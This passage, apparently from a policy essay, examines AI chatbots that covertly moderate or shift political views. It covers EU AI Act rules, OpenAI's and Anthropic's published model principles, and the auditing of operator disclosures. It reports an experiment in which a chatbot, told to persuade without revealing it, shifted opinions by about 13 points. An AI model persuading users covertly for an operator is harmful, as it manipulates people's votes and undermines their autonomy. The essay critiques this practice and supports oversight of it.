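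A very large campaign is harder to assess. If hidden questioning changed the result of a referendum, many people might lose money or a public service. A regulator would have to show that the questioning changed enough votes to affect the result, and that the result caused harm, not just that some people disliked it. It is also unclear whether a distorted vote is a significant harm in itself. The preamble mentions health and financial interests "in particular", which leaves room for other interests, but the guidelines do not settle the question.

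Other parts of the Act might apply where the ban does not. The Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence an election, a referendum or how people vote, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. An operator could reply that it intends only to make opinions calmer, not to influence how people vote.

### What AI companies' own rules say

AI companies' rules for their models are stricter than the law in some ways. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized it around five values, including honesty and human agency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. An assistant that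 asks people to explain policies would fit that description if it helped them find gaps in their knowledge, but not if it only wore down their confidence.

The previous year's version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), said the company would not allow anyone to use its models for large-scale manipulation or for "undermining human autonomy". In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. OpenAI also pledged in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) never to use system instructions in ChatGPT to compromise the model's objectivity on purpose.

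Anthropic published a constitution for its model, Claude, in January 2026. It says Claude should change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and never by exploiting psychological weaknesses. It also asks Claude to protect people's epistemic autonomy, partly because Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. As a test for manipulation, it says something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, or that would upset the person if they found out.

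An assistant with a hidden aim of moderating people's views would fail that test. OpenAI's pledge covers the company's conduct in its own product, whereas Anthropic's test applies to each conversation, including those where another company wrote the system instructions. But both companies let operators change some of their models' default behaviour. A debating club can ask for one-sided arguments, for example, so a model has to work out whether an operator's instructions serve the user or work against her.

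Written rules also do not guarantee that models will follow them. The chatbot in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment ran on GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, and had instructions to persuade people about policy without revealing that it was doing so. It shifted opinions by about 13 points when people did not see those instructions. OpenAI might reply that the chatbot argued with facts and that this was research, but a real campaign could have given the model the same instructions, and the model would have had little way to distinguish the campaign from research.

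### Checking that a disclosure is true

A statement of purpose is reliable only if the operator is honest, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that such disclosures should be legally binding and open to audit. If an operator claims to question both sides equally, an auditor can test this with matched conversations, as described earlier. The auditor would also need the full system instructions, a dated record of every change to them, and a list of the groups the operator had invited. Publishing the instructions would let journalists and rival campaigns look for problems too, although most users would never read them.

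The EU's rules on political advertising offer a possible model. Advertisers must say that an advertisement is political and who sponsored it. If they used personal data to target it, they must also explain how they chose its audience. These rules do not govern chatbots, but a similar rule for assistants would let the woman find out who was paying for the questions and whether she was getting them because she supported cap and trade.
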